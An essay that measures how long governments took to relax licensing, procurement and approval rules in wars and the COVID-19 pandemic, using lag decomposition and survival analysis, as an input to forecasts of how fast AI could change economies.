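# How long crises take to loosen legal rules: the historical record and its use in AI forecasts

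## What is being measured, and when does the clock start and stop?

Governments often suspend their own rules in a crisis such as a war, pandemic, bank panic or fuel shortage. These may include rules on who can practise a profession, how the state buys equipment, which drugs can be sold or how much capital a bank must hold. Some suspensions come within hours of the event and others take years. Many rules stay the same, and after some crises legislators make rules stricter.

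A forecast of how fast AI will change an economy needs an assumption about how long a legal barrier lasts once a government badly wants it gone, perhaps because a rival state is pulling ahead or an epidemic is spreading. An AI system may be able to do work that the law reserves for a licensed human, or design a drug that nobody can sell before a regulator approves it. In ordinary times such barriers can last for decades. Past crises are the obvious source for an estimate of the delay in an emergency, but estimates based on them vary widely, partly because they use different start and end dates.

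A *trigger* is the dated event that starts the count, such as an invasion, a first reported case or a bank failure. A *relaxation* is a legal change that lets people do what a licensing, procurement, approval or similar rule had forbidden or delayed. The *lag* is the number of days from the trigger to the date the relaxation takes legal effect. A minister's speech or a draft bill does not end the lag. Emergency spending and new restrictions such as quarantines are not relaxations, because they free nobody from an existing rule.

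One crisis usually bears on many rules, each with its own lag, so the unit for counting is the *crisis–rule pair*, meaning one rule in one crisis.

### The parts of a lag

The practice of dividing a policy delay into parts comes from a debate about recessions. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the economist Milton Friedman doubted that governments could steady an economy by intervening whenever it faltered, because a stimulus might take effect only after the slump had ended and so become another disturbance. He divided the delay into the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper on the same debate, credits him with these three types of lag.

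For legal rules, the lag defined above can be divided into three parts. The *recognition lag* lasts until officials see the problem, the *decision lag* until they act, and the *implementation lag* until their act takes legal effect. A *take-up lag* follows, from legal effect to use in practice. Friedman's middle period covers both decision and implementation, since he included the time needed to print new tax forms and inform taxpayers. Separating the two is useful for legal rules because a legislature can vote on one day and set a start date months later.

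Two of his remarks also apply to legal rules. He pointed out that the recognition lag could be negative if officials forecast accurately and acted before the need arose, although he thought forecasters had a poor record. Likewise, a government that expects a war can loosen its procurement rules before the fighting starts. He also observed that the middle lag depends heavily on the kind of action. A central bank can buy securities very quickly, a tax change takes considerably longer, and a change in public spending probably takes the longest.

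Friedman then suggested that the order roughly reverses for the final lag, so that the measures a government can take fastest are the slowest to have an effect. He called much of this analysis "admittedly highly conjectural", and it concerned money and spending, not licences, but something similar could easily happen with law. An agency can publish a promise of leniency in an afternoon, while a hospital or manufacturer that could lose a lot in court may wait for stronger legal protection.

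### Four instruments, from quickest to slowest

The quickest instrument is usually *enforcement discretion*, in which an agency announces that it will not penalise breaches of a rule that stays in force. Because the rule itself does not change, the announcement can take effect as soon as it is published. It is also the weakest protection, because the agency can change its mind and other parties may keep their own right to sue. An agency can also stop checking for breaches. On 13 March 2020 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, announced that it would suspend its non-emergency inspections, but it left the standards in place (CMS, 2020).

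A *waiver* is a formal and usually temporary suspension of a rule under *standing authority*, an existing legal power that lets an official suspend the rule without new legislation. The legislature has already done the slow work of granting that power, sometimes decades earlier. American usage of the term varies. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" only where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a requirement, and "exemption" where the permission is implicit.

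Blanket waivers are faster than individual ones because they cover everyone in a class automatically. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) gives the example of the Federal Transit Administration, which issued blanket waivers of several provisions because of Hurricane Sandy. An individual waiver requires an application, a justification and a case-by-case review, so its lag varies by applicant.

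An *emergency rule* takes more work. The agency writes a new binding regulation but skips or postpones the usual public consultation. US agencies must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and then wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect, but they can skip these steps for "good cause". Staff still have to draft the text and clear it with lawyers, and a court may later reject the agency's claim of good cause.

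A *new statute* is normally the slowest, since it needs a majority in one or two legislative chambers and often a signature. It can also do things no agency has the power to do.

This order is only a tendency. On 6 March 2020 the US president signed a coronavirus spending act that let the health secretary lift limits on where Medicare patients had to be when they saw a doctor by video. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020), the act added these telehealth limits to the requirements that the secretary could already waive in an emergency. The act came nine days before the secretary used the existing waiver power to loosen a licensing rule.

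### One waiver, many lags

That licensing waiver shows how much the measured time depends on the choice of dates. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, ordinarily requires doctors to hold a licence in the state where they provide the service. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services waive this requirement for doctors with an equivalent licence from another state, if no state in the emergency area has barred them from practice (Social Security Administration, *Authority to Waive Requirements During National Emergencies*).

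The secretary can use the power only if the president has declared an emergency or disaster and the secretary has declared a public health emergency. The secretary must also notify Congress at least two days before using the power, but may then backdate the waiver to the beginning of the emergency.

The clock could start on 21 January 2020, when the CDC's *First Travel-related Case of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Detected in United States* (2020) reported a confirmed infection in a traveller back from Wuhan. On 31 January Azar (2020), then the health secretary, signed a determination that a public health emergency had existed since 27 January. Trump (2020) declared a national emergency in *Proclamation 9994* on 13 March, dating it from 1 March. Azar issued the waiver at 6 p.m. on 15 March and made it retroactive to 1 March, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported at the time.

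The day counts below are plain subtraction from those published dates.

| Clock starts | Days to 15 March (waiver issued) | Days to 1 March (backdated effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January: first confirmed US case | 54 | 40 |
| 27 January: backdated start of the health emergency | 48 | 34 |
| 31 January: secretary signs the health emergency | 44 | 30 |
| 1 March: backdated start of the national emergency | 14 | 0 |
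| 13 March: president declares the national emergency | 2 | −12 |

Treating press releases as the legal record would add another figure, a lag of zero, because on 13 March the head of CMS spoke of "the nationwide waivers we are activating today". The law firm Winston & Strawn reported that the waivers were announced on 13 March, took effect on 15 March and applied retroactively to 1 March. Another firm, Hooper Lundy, noted in its alert *Section 1135 Waivers Issued Following President's Emergency Declaration* that the waiver document of 15 March carried the earlier date of 13 March.

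The 54 days fall into three stretches: 10 days from the first case to the health emergency, 42 from there to the national emergency, and 2 more to the waiver. The last stretch can safely be labelled implementation, though its length probably reflects the statute more than the speed of the officials, because two days is exactly the minimum notice that Congress must receive. The first two stretches do not divide as clearly into recognition and decision. A secretary who saw a health emergency in January had not necessarily seen a need for doctors to work across state lines. That need was far plainer by 12 March, when the proclamation counted 1,645 infected people from 47 states, so much of the 42 days may have been recognition. The public documents cannot settle this, because they show when officials signed a decision but usually not when they realised it was needed.

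Official declarations are a poor place to start the clock because the officials under study choose the date. A president could delay a declaration until the waivers were ready to sign, and the measured lag would be almost zero however slow the response had been. A first case or an invasion is a better starting point because officials have much less control over when it happens. But the clock may then run for weeks before anybody needs the rule changed, so 54 days overstates how long officials took to act on a known problem.

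54 days is too long an estimate for a forecaster who assumes that the government already wants to remove the barrier. Two days is a poor substitute, because it comes from a country whose legislature had already created the waiver power and whose president had just activated it.

The end date is easier to choose. For forecasting, the clock should stop on 15 March, the first day on which a doctor could rely on the change. A backdated waiver allows Medicare to pay for a visit that broke the rule on 5 March, and it can protect the doctor from sanctions, but it cannot bring about visits that the rule had already prevented. The −12 in the table is therefore valid for accounting but does not measure how soon people gained a new freedom. It also differs from Friedman's negative lag, in which officials act early.

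Perhaps the clock should not stop at the federal waiver, because it governed only federal payment, and the states decide who may practise medicine within their borders. CMS's *COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Blanket Waivers for Health Care Providers* said that state licence requirements "would continue to apply unless waived by the state". Shortly after the federal waiver, Morgan Lewis found that only ten states and the District of Columbia had issued some form of waiver themselves, and Florida's covered only work for the Red Cross or the state health department. In the other states, a doctor with no local licence and no other exemption gained a right to be paid for work that was still unlawful, so the federal waiver made no practical difference to them.

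Out-of-state video visits were still complicated 40 days after the federal waiver. In *Telehealth & COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2020), a memo dated 24 April, managers at one health-care organisation warned staff that many states, though not all, had adopted licensing waivers or faster registration. They sent every request for an out-of-state video visit to a task force for review.

The federal payment rule and each state's licence rule are thus separate crisis–rule pairs. Where several rules block the same activity, people have to wait until the last one is loosened. Hooper Lundy's *Increased Flexibility for Out-of-State Physicians to Assist with COVID-19 Response* reports that New York's governor opened practice to out-of-state clinicians on 18 March, so the wait there was 57 days from the first US case.

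### Rules that have not given way yet

A *censored case* is a pair in which the rule had not been relaxed when observation stopped, so only a minimum lag is known. If a researcher had stopped collecting data on 17 March, 56 days after the first US case, New York's licence rule would still have been in force, and its lag could only have been recorded as "more than 56 days".

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty whenever a study ends with some patients still alive. Their methods, called survival analysis, work for any wait that ends in an event. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, describes such data with two functions. Applied to rules, the *survival curve* gives the share still in force at each time after the trigger, and the *hazard* is the chance that a rule still in force is relaxed in the next day or month.

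Five invented cases are enough to show how the arithmetic works.

| Case | Outcome | Rules under observation just before | Share still in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Relaxation on day 2 | 5 | 80% |
| B | Relaxation on day 10 | 4 | 60% |
| C | No relaxation by day 20, when the records stop | 3 | 60% |
| D | Relaxation on day 45 | 2 | 30% |
| E | No relaxation by day 100, when the records stop | 1 | 30% |

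The curve starts at 100%. On day 2 one of the five rules changes, and the curve falls to 80%. On day 10 one of the remaining four changes, and the curve falls to three quarters of 80%, or 60%. Observation of case C then ends. The curve stays at 60% because no rule has changed, but only two rules are still under observation. When one of those two changes on day 45, the curve halves to 30%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which produces a curve that descends in steps. If *T* is the lag, the survival curve is *S(t)* = P(*T* > *t*), and here *S*(45) = 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.30.

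Two shortcuts for handling the censored cases give lower medians than the survival curve does. Dropping those cases leaves lags of 2, 10 and 45 days, with a median of 10. Treating C and E as if their rules had ended on the last day of observation gives a median of 20. On the survival curve, the share of rules still in force first drops below half on day 45. That gives a median of 45 days, more than four times the lowest estimate from the same data.

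The hazard is the number of relaxations divided by the total time that rules spent at risk. Over the first ten days, case A contributes 2 days and the other four cases contribute 10 each, for a total of 42 rule-days. Two relaxations in 42 rule-days give a hazard of about 4.8% a day. From day 10 to day 100, there is one relaxation in 135 rule-days, or about 0.7% a day. In this made-up set, a rule that survives the first ten days is much less likely to be relaxed on any given day afterwards, so a forecaster who kept using the early rate would predict far too many relaxations.

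The curve ends at 30% because the observations end, so that figure does not measure the *never-relaxed share*, the fraction of rules that a crisis does not loosen at all. Rule E might have been loosened on day 101 or might still be in force a century later.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as the cases still under observation. That may be reasonable for patients who move to another city, but the assumption is a serious problem in studies of crises. Researchers often stop watching a rule because the crisis has passed, and the pressure to relax the rule has usually passed with it. If that happened in case C and its rule was never going to change, the true share still in force after day 45 is two in five, or 40%, and the method's 30% makes the rules look easier to change than they were. Worse, many such rules never enter a dataset, because agencies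 announce their waivers but hardly anyone announces that a rule has stayed in force.

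## How long did wars take to change procurement, production and labour rules?

The wartime cases share that bias, because historians tend to remember the rules that changed. But they are easier to date than most, because a government at war has usually needed a statute or a signed order to loosen a procurement or labour rule, and both carry dates. Each lag below is again one date subtracted from another.

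### Britain, 1914–15

The closest wartime parallel to professional licensing is union control of work in British engineering and shipbuilding. In 1914 the unions kept skilled work for men who had learned the trade, usually through an apprenticeship. They also enforced the boundaries between trades and, in some workshops, limited how much each man produced. An employer who put a woman or a labourer on a skilled man's lathe risked a strike.

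Britain went to war on 4 August 1914. Employers soon wanted the craft rules relaxed, but according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Munitions of War*, their talks with the unions had produced nothing by Christmas. The government was slow to see the problem. The War Office bought mainly from state factories and a few armament firms, and until March 1915 the war secretary, Lord Kitchener, held that any skilled engineer who wished to enlist should be free to do so. David Lloyd George, who became Minister of Munitions in June 1915, later told the House of Commons that in May 1915 Germany was making about 250,000 shells a day, most of them high explosive, while Britain was making 2,500 high-explosive shells and 13,000 shrapnel shells.

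On 20 February 1915 a government committee recommended that the unions suspend their restrictive rules on munitions work. Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, met union leaders at the Treasury from 17 to 19 March, and most of them signed the Treasury Agreement. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), the unions would suspend, for the length of the war, rules that restricted output or limited the use of semi-skilled and female labour. In return, the government would make its contractors promise to restore those rules afterwards.

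The agreement had little force. The Spectator (1915) reported that month that the leaders had promised only to recommend the terms to their unions. The miners' representatives withdrew on the first day, according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and the main engineers' union signed only after separate assurances. That union wanted the change confined to firms doing war work and a limit on those firms' profits. According to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP asked on 20 April whether the government had any power to act if one side refused arbitration. The arrangement had no practical effect in the workshops, according to Britannica. Because it changed no law, it does not count as the end of the lag.

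The Munitions of War Act of 2 July 1915 let the Minister of Munitions declare a factory a "controlled establishment". There it suspended any "rule, practice, or custom not having the force of law" that tended to restrict production or employment, and made it an offence to urge workers to keep to one. The state took part of any profit above the pre-war level. The owner also had to restore the old practices after the war, and faced a fine of up to £50 for breaking that undertaking. *Employers and Workmen Under the Munitions of War Acts* (Fyfe, 1917) explained the scheme to employers and workers, drawing on Fyfe's experience of chairing the tribunals that enforced it in Glasgow.

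The act came 332 days after the outbreak of war. The committee's report of 20 February, 200 days into the war and 132 days before the act, is a reasonable marker for official recognition of the problem. The 132 days are the better guide to how long a government takes to remove a craft restriction once it wants to, and the government spent most of them bargaining with the people the restriction protected.

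The delay could also be counted from 14 May 1915, when the military correspondent of *The Times* blamed a lack of high explosive for the army's failure to destroy enemy defences. The political crisis that followed brought in a coalition government and the Ministry of Munitions. The act became law 49 days after that report. But the Treasury Agreement, which supplied the act's terms on union rules, had been reached 56 days before the report. The 49 days therefore measure how quickly Parliament could turn an existing agreement into law under a new government.

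The earliest defensible end date is 2 July, because the suspension applied to a factory only once the minister had declared it controlled. The original act did not let the minister declare state-owned works controlled. An amending act of 27 January 1916, 541 days after the outbreak of war, extended the power to them.

Unlike a licensing waiver, the act suspended only customs without the force of law, which the unions had made and enforced by threatening to strike. A government that waives a licensing statute can remove the barrier directly, since the courts will stop enforcing it. The British government could make the customs unenforceable, but it still needed employers to defy their own workers. Four weeks after the act, The Spectator reported, Lloyd George was appealing to union leaders to persuade their members to relax the rules. In December, he complained to the Commons that few employers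 had tried to change them. The state could not enforce the act until an employer put unskilled workers on the machines, and employers whose profits the same law had limited saw little reason to start a dispute with their workers.

### The United States, 1940–41

Eleven days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Congress passed a statute to free wartime contracts from ordinary contract law. This was one of the fastest statutory relaxations on record, but the eleven-day figure is misleading because Congress had already relaxed the most important of these rules, and because the statute did not free anyone from them on the day it passed.

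Peacetime law required the armed services to advertise most purchases. A department published a specification, invited sealed bids and generally accepted the lowest. The procedure guarded against favouritism and overcharging, but it was slow because firms could not bid on a warship or an air base until the plans were finished.

Congress began making exceptions before the war in Europe started. On 25 April 1939 it let the Navy pay builders at outlying bases their costs plus a fixed fee, according to a history in the Navy Department Library. Builders could start work under these contracts before the plans were complete. Congress extended the arrangement to bases inside the United States on 11 June 1940, a month after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries.

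Two broader laws followed within weeks. An act of 28 June 1940 let the Navy negotiate contracts directly with chosen firms. As the U.S. Congress restated it in 1942, this power applied during the emergency the president had declared on 8 September 1939, whenever he judged that negotiation served national defence. On 2 July the U.S. Congress (1940) let the Army build plants and buy weapons "with or without advertising". The act also let the Army pay suppliers up to 30% of the contract price in advance, and it suspended the legal limits on the number of Army aircraft. In 1941 the U.S. Congress gave the Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships, a similar power to negotiate.

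The Army's act also named rules that Congress refused to loosen, which is unusual for a statute that relaxes a rule. A 1936 law set labour standards for government suppliers, and Congress stated that a contract did not escape that law merely because the Army had awarded it without advertising. Congress also barred contracts that paid a percentage of cost, under which a supplier earns more by spending more.

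By December 1941, the services had been negotiating contracts for well over a year. The U.S. Congress' *First War Powers Act, 1941* (1941), which became law on 18 December, went further. It allowed the president to authorise departments to make and amend contracts, and to pay in advance, without regard to the laws on contracting. The Act changed nothing for the War and Navy Departments until Roosevelt authorised them, along with the Maritime Commission, in Executive Order 9001 on 27 December. The lag from Pearl Harbor should therefore be counted as 20 days, nine of which came after the statute.

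### Relaxation before the trigger

The American dates give very different lags depending on which event starts the clock.

| Clock starts | Navy may negotiate (28 June 1940) | Army may negotiate (2 July 1940) | Executive Order 9001 (27 December 1941) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1939: Germany invades Poland | 301 | 305 | 848 |
| 10 May 1940: Germany attacks in the west | 49 | 53 | 596 |
| 22 June 1940: France signs an armistice | 6 | 10 | 553 |
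| 7 December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | −527 | −523 | 20 |

The second row looks the most plausible for the two negotiation laws. Congress could hardly have drafted, debated and passed them in the few days after the armistice, and it was under less pressure to act the previous winter, when there was little fighting in western Europe. Pearl Harbor is the natural starting point for the executive order, since Congress passed the enabling act for a war the country had just entered.

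Congress relaxed the advertising rule for American procurement 523 days before 7 December 1941, in response to an earlier shock. In a study that measures lags from 7 December, recording this one as zero would wrongly suggest that Congress reacted instantly, and recording it as −523 days would lower the average without describing a real delay. In survival analysis terms, the rule was not at risk on that date, so it cannot contribute a lag to a curve that starts there.

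Leaving out the period before a war creates a different problem, because it leaves an odd sample of rules that survived until the war began. Some survive because everyone wants to keep them. Others survive because they hardly matter once the main obstacle has gone, and a legislature can repeal those in days. December 1941 fits the second case fairly well. The services already had the power to negotiate contracts, and officials had 17 months of experience with it, so the new act extended a practice that Congress had accepted.

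It is better to treat negotiation and the remaining contract law as separate crisis–rule pairs and to date each from the event that prompted the change. This gives lags of 49, 53 and 20 days. The method can be abused, because a researcher who already knows when the law changed can always pick a recent event as the trigger. Choosing the trigger before looking up the date of the change would help, but few historians do this.

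In the 1930s, the War Department was already writing bills for Congress to enact as soon as it declared war, including one that would have let the president suspend laws. According to the *Report on War Department Bills* by the Special Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry, Senator Clark introduced the bills on 6 February 1935 so that the public could discuss them before any emergency. Congress may or may not have borrowed from those drafts in 1941, but the idea it took up was one that senators had debated almost seven years earlier.

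The 20-day lag thus comes from a government that had watched a war approach for more than two years, and it would be a poor estimate for a government surprised by a crisis. When a crisis comes with long warning, it is more useful to measure how early in the warning period the rules start to loosen. In 1940 they started to loosen about seven weeks after the first large shock, while the country was still at peace.

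### Korea, 1950–51

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and President Truman signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September, 75 days later. Most of the act tightened control over business by letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate materials, and fix prices and wages. One part relaxed antitrust law by protecting competing firms that made voluntary agreements, at the government's request, to support defence production.

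After the Second World War, the U.S. Congress made advertising the norm again but wrote the wartime exceptions into a permanent procurement law. An agency could negotiate a contract without advertising if an urgent public need would not allow the delay, or if it judged negotiation necessary in the public interest during a national emergency declared by the president or Congress.

The first exception was available on the day of the invasion, so the lag for urgent purchases was zero. The broader one required a declaration of emergency, which the U.S. Code dates to 16 December 1950, 174 days after the invasion. Truman could have signed the proclamation in June, so drafting and votes did not cause the delay. He signed it after China had entered the war and driven back the UN forces.

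Congress then revived the contract powers of the First War Powers Act on 12 January 1951, and Truman put them into effect with Executive Order 10210 on 2 February. That was 222 days after the invasion and 69 days after the main Chinese offensive of 25 November 1950. Essentially the same relaxation had taken 20 days in 1941. The extra power probably did not seem necessary in the first months of the war, because the services could already negotiate urgent purchases.

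Congress later made this power permanent too. *50 USC 1431* closely follows the wording of the 1941 act and lets the president authorise defence agencies to make or amend contracts without regard to other contract law. In later American wars, the two relaxations that had taken Congress the most effort in 1940 and 1941 were therefore mostly available already under standing law.

### Iraq and Afghanistan, 2001–04

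By the time of these wars, an American commander with an urgent need faced a long chain of approvals. Somebody had to validate the requirement, find money, test the equipment and choose a supplier. The military could skip competition in an emergency, but that sped up only the choice of supplier.

Congress took a first step in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003, which required the defence secretary to set up procedures for quickly buying and fielding urgently needed equipment. The act was signed on 2 December 2002, more than a year after the war in Afghanistan began and 108 days before the invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003.

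Homemade roadside bombs, known as improvised explosive devices, became a leading cause of American deaths in Iraq over the following year. On 28 October 2004 the authorisation act for fiscal year 2005 created a power called rapid acquisition authority. If the defence secretary found in writing that a lack of equipment had led to combat deaths, a senior official could set aside laws and regulations on setting requirements, testing products and choosing suppliers. Congress capped its use at $100 million a year and set a goal of awarding contracts within 15 days.

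The lag is 588 days from the invasion of Iraq and 1,117 from the start of the Afghan war on 7 October 2001. Both figures exaggerate the delay, because the law was a response to roadside bombs, a threat that hardly existed in the first weeks of either war. That threat has no obvious start date, but the Army set up a task force on it in October 2003, which is good evidence that officials had recognised the problem by then. The law followed roughly a year later.

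In its original form, the power also had a built-in delay, because the secretary could use the waiver only after a danger had killed soldiers. Some standing authorities contain a similar condition, and a forecaster who knows only that the authority exists will underestimate the lag.

### Ukraine, 2022–23

Ukraine loosened its own procurement rules four days after Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Public bodies there normally bought through Prozorro, an open electronic system that reformers had built to fight corruption. In Resolution No. 169, the cabinet let them buy goods and services without the competitive procedures in the country's procurement laws. The cabinet didn't have to wait for a new statute, and few people were likely to object with Russian forces near the capital. In October the cabinet restored competitive bidding for most civilian purchases.

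The countries that supplied Ukraine with weapons moved much more slowly. In the United States, the shipments depleted stocks of missiles and artillery shells, and manufacturers hesitated to expand production without long contracts. The annual defence authorisation act, signed 302 days after the invasion, on 23 December 2022, made it easier to place Ukraine-related orders without competition and allowed multi-year contracts for listed munitions. The Pentagon already had considerable flexibility under existing emergency exceptions, so the 302 days measure only how long it waited for more. The act's annual schedule probably explains part of the delay, because legislators who want to change procurement rules usually add the change to that bill instead of seeking a separate vote.

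The European Union took longer still. Its Act in Support of Ammunition Production entered into force on 25 July 2023, 516 days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of the act was a €500 million subsidy scheme, which did not loosen any rules. But it also required member states to give ammunition plants priority when handling building and operating permits, and it made joint purchasing easier. The European Commission did not propose the act until 3 May 2023, 433 days after the invasion. It was then passed and in force within 83 days.

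Recognition lag explains at most part of those 433 days, since European governments knew early in the war that Ukraine needed shells. At first they sent ammunition from their own stocks, and obstacles to building factories mattered much less while those stocks lasted. EU procurement law also contained exceptions for urgent defence purchases in a crisis, which individual states could use from the first day.

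### Fast and slow cases

The table uses the trigger that best fits each case and the first date people could rely on the change. For Ukraine's resolution, that was the day it was adopted.

| Case and trigger | Rule relaxed | Instrument | Legal effect | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, outbreak of war, 4 August 1914 | Craft restrictions in munitions factories | New statute | 2 July 1915 | 332 |
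| US, German attack in the west, 10 May 1940 | Advertising of Navy contracts | New statute | 28 June 1940 | 49 |
| US, same trigger | Advertising of Army contracts | New statute | 2 July 1940 | 53 |
| US, Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Remaining contract law | New statute, then executive order | 27 December 1941 | 20 |
| US, invasion of South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Antitrust law for defence agreements | New statute | 8 September 1950 | 75 |
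| US, same trigger | Advertising, beyond urgent purchases | Proclamation under standing authority | 16 December 1950 | 174 |
| US, same trigger | Remaining contract law | Revived statute, then executive order | 2 February 1951 | 222 |
| US, invasion of Iraq, 20 March 2003 | Requirement, testing and supplier rules for urgent equipment | New statute | 28 October 2004 | 588 |
| Ukraine, Russian invasion, 24 February 2022 | Competitive tendering | Cabinet resolution | 28 February 2022 | 4 |
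| US, same trigger | Competition rules and limits on multi-year contracts | New statute | 23 December 2022 | 302 |
| EU, same trigger | Permitting and joint purchasing rules | New EU regulation | 25 July 2023 | 516 |

The two shortest lags were in countries that had just been attacked directly. Governments that were fighting abroad or supplying another country's war generally took months. The US laws of mid-1940 are an exception. The United States was still at peace, but the fall of France had convinced many Americans that they might have to fight without their strongest ally on the continent.

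The type of legal instrument explains only part of the lag. The Navy's act, which took 49 days, and rapid acquisition authority, which took 588, were both new statutes. In the Korean War, a power that needed only a signature went unused for almost six months. Standing authority makes a short lag possible, but somebody still has to decide that the situation is bad enough to use it.

Britain's 332 days are an exception because the rule protected an organised group that could stop production. Procurement rules also have defenders, such as auditors and firms that expect to lose a negotiated contract, but none of them could shut down a shipyard. A professional body today would probably fall between the two. It can lobby and sue, and it may be able to strike, but a government can change a licensing law without first winning over shop-floor workers.

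Several of the longest lags also involved rules that had already stopped restricting officials much. American officials in 2022 and European ones in 2023 could make urgent purchases throughout the wait, and the new laws mainly helped with longer contracts and larger factories. For a forecast of when the first emergency purchase becomes legal, the lag in those cases is close to zero. The waits of 302 and 516 days are more relevant to forecasts of a permanent expansion of production, which usually needs permits and contracts that last for years.

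## How long did pandemics take to change licensing and approval rules?

In most of the wartime cases, one government was deciding whether to loosen one rule, so personalities or chance could easily have determined how long the change took. The COVID-19 pandemic allows a better comparison. In early 2020, each of the 50 US states generally required doctors to hold a licence from that state before treating patients there, and each had to decide within a few weeks whether to lift the requirement. The federal waiver of 15 March covered only Medicare payment.

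### Out-of-state doctors in 2020

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, kept a running list called *U.S. States and Territories Modifying Requirements for Telehealth in Response to COVID-19* (2020). It gives or links to the dates for Alaska, California and Florida. McBride's *Gubernatorial Strategies for Health Care Workforce and Facility Capacity* (2020) collects orders from Massachusetts and Delaware, and the Association of American Medical Colleges' *50-State Survey* (2020) links to notices from Georgia, Kansas and New Jersey. The date for Maine comes from the Maine Policy Institute's *What effects did Gov. Mills' emergency licensing orders have on Maine's workforce*. New York's order is the one of 18 March described earlier. Each lag is calculated by subtracting the earlier date from the later one.

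| State | First case (2020) | State emergency declared | Licence rule relaxed | Days from first case | Days from declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 25 January | 4 March | 4 March | 39 | 0 |
| Massachusetts | 1 February | 10 March | 17 March | 45 | 7 |
| Florida | 1 March | 9 March | 16 March | 15 | 7 |
| New York | 1 March | 7 March | 18 March | 17 | 11 |
| Georgia | 2 March | 14 March | 16 March | 14 | 2 |
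| New Jersey | 4 March | 9 March | 20 March | 16 | 11 |
| Kansas | 7 March | 12 March | 20 March | 13 | 8 |
| Delaware | 11 March | 12 March | 23 March | 12 | 11 |
| Maine | 12 March | 15 March | 20 March | 8 | 5 |
| Alaska | 12 March | 11 March | 10 April | 29 | 30 |

The median lag is 15.5 days from the state's first case, with a range of 8 to 45, and 7.5 days from the state's emergency declaration, with a range of 0 to 30. Declarations make poor triggers, as California shows. Its governor put the licensing change in the emergency proclamation itself, so the lag from the declaration is zero, although the state had known about its first case for 39 days.

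Counting from local first cases is also flawed, because much of the variation in the fifth column reflects when the virus happened to arrive. The states were evidently responding to the same national events. Eight of the ten acted between 16 and 23 March, though their first cases were spread over almost six weeks. Massachusetts had its first case 40 days before Maine but changed its rule only three days earlier. The median for the ten states is 58 days when counted from the first US case on 21 January, and 6 days when counted from the president's declaration of 13 March.

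Alaska took the longest to change its rules after its declaration, and it is the only state in the table that used a new statute. The other nine relied on governors, health officials or licensing boards.

Some states relaxed their rules more than others. New York let doctors with a licence from any other state start work. Georgia, Kansas and New Jersey asked them to apply for a temporary licence, and California required approval from its emergency medical services agency. In those four states, each doctor could lawfully start work only somewhat after the date in the table. Florida's order broadened its earlier Red Cross waiver. Foley & Lardner's *COVID-19*, a law firm's alert, dates the change to 17 March, a day later than the federation does.

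### How quickly the other states followed

These ten states have orders that are easy to date, so they may not be typical. Lists that lawyers and associations published during those weeks give a rough picture of the whole country. In mid-March, Morgan Lewis found some form of waiver in ten states and the District of Columbia. On about 18 March, Foley & Lardner named eight states, leaving out the District of Columbia and Oregon because their declarations only alluded to waivers. By noon on 23 March, a list on the legal news site JD Supra (2020) included 26 states and the District of Columbia, plus two states that allowed out-of-state doctors to practise by telemedicine only. On 6 April, McBride, who ran the National Governors Association, told governors that nearly all states had taken some action on licensing.

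At least half the states had therefore acted within 62 days of the first US case and 10 days of the national emergency declaration. The real count on 23 March was higher, because the JD Supra list omits Kansas and Maine, which had both acted three days earlier. Such omissions were common, and on 13 April the Association of American Medical Colleges still listed Maine and Alaska as having changed nothing.

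Ten states had relaxed their rules by about 17 March and 26 by 23 March, so a state still enforcing its rule that week had a roughly 8% to 10% chance of relaxing it each day. None of the ten states in the table had relaxed its rule in the first six weeks after 21 January. The daily chance was close to zero until the country became alarmed, and then it jumped. A forecaster who averages over the whole period would predict too many early relaxations and too few in mid-March.

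States moved quickly even though their governors had little practice at easing licensing rules in an emergency. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Occupational Licensing* (2020), only three governors before the pandemic had used executive orders to lift licensing requirements temporarily during an emergency. In 2020 all 50 states eased licensing in some way. The National Governors Association's *Rethinking Occupational Licensing After COVID-19* counts 15 executive orders on licensing by ten governors between 2016 and 2019, but the most common kind was an order to review the state's licensing system.

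Governors had broad legal power to loosen rules in an emergency, but little precedent for using it. Maine's emergency law lets the governor suspend a statute if strict compliance would "prevent, hinder or delay necessary action". McBride notes that 18 states and the District of Columbia had also adopted a uniform law that let volunteers with an out-of-state licence practise as soon as an emergency was declared, provided they registered. For those volunteers, the lag from the declaration was close to zero. Someone who forecast the response in 2019 from how often governors had used such powers would have been badly wrong, and would have done better to read the emergency statutes.

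Federal pressure seems to have had little effect on the states that acted early. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the health secretary wrote to governors on 24 March asking them to admit practitioners licensed elsewhere. More than half of the states had already done so.

### Prescribing without an examination

The federal government directly controlled a related rule, which since 2008 has generally required doctors to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug, such as an opioid or a stimulant, over the internet. The law has an exception for public health emergencies, which the Drug Enforcement Administration invoked on 16 March 2020. This was 55 days after the first US case and 45 days after the health secretary signed the emergency declaration that the exception requires.

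Besides the declaration, the exception required the health secretary to designate the areas and drugs it would cover, with the attorney general's agreement. But no legislature had to vote and no agency had to write a new regulation, so nearly all of the 45 days must have been recognition or decision lag. In February, few officials expected Americans to start avoiding doctors' offices soon. The exception was in use three days after the president declared a national emergency.

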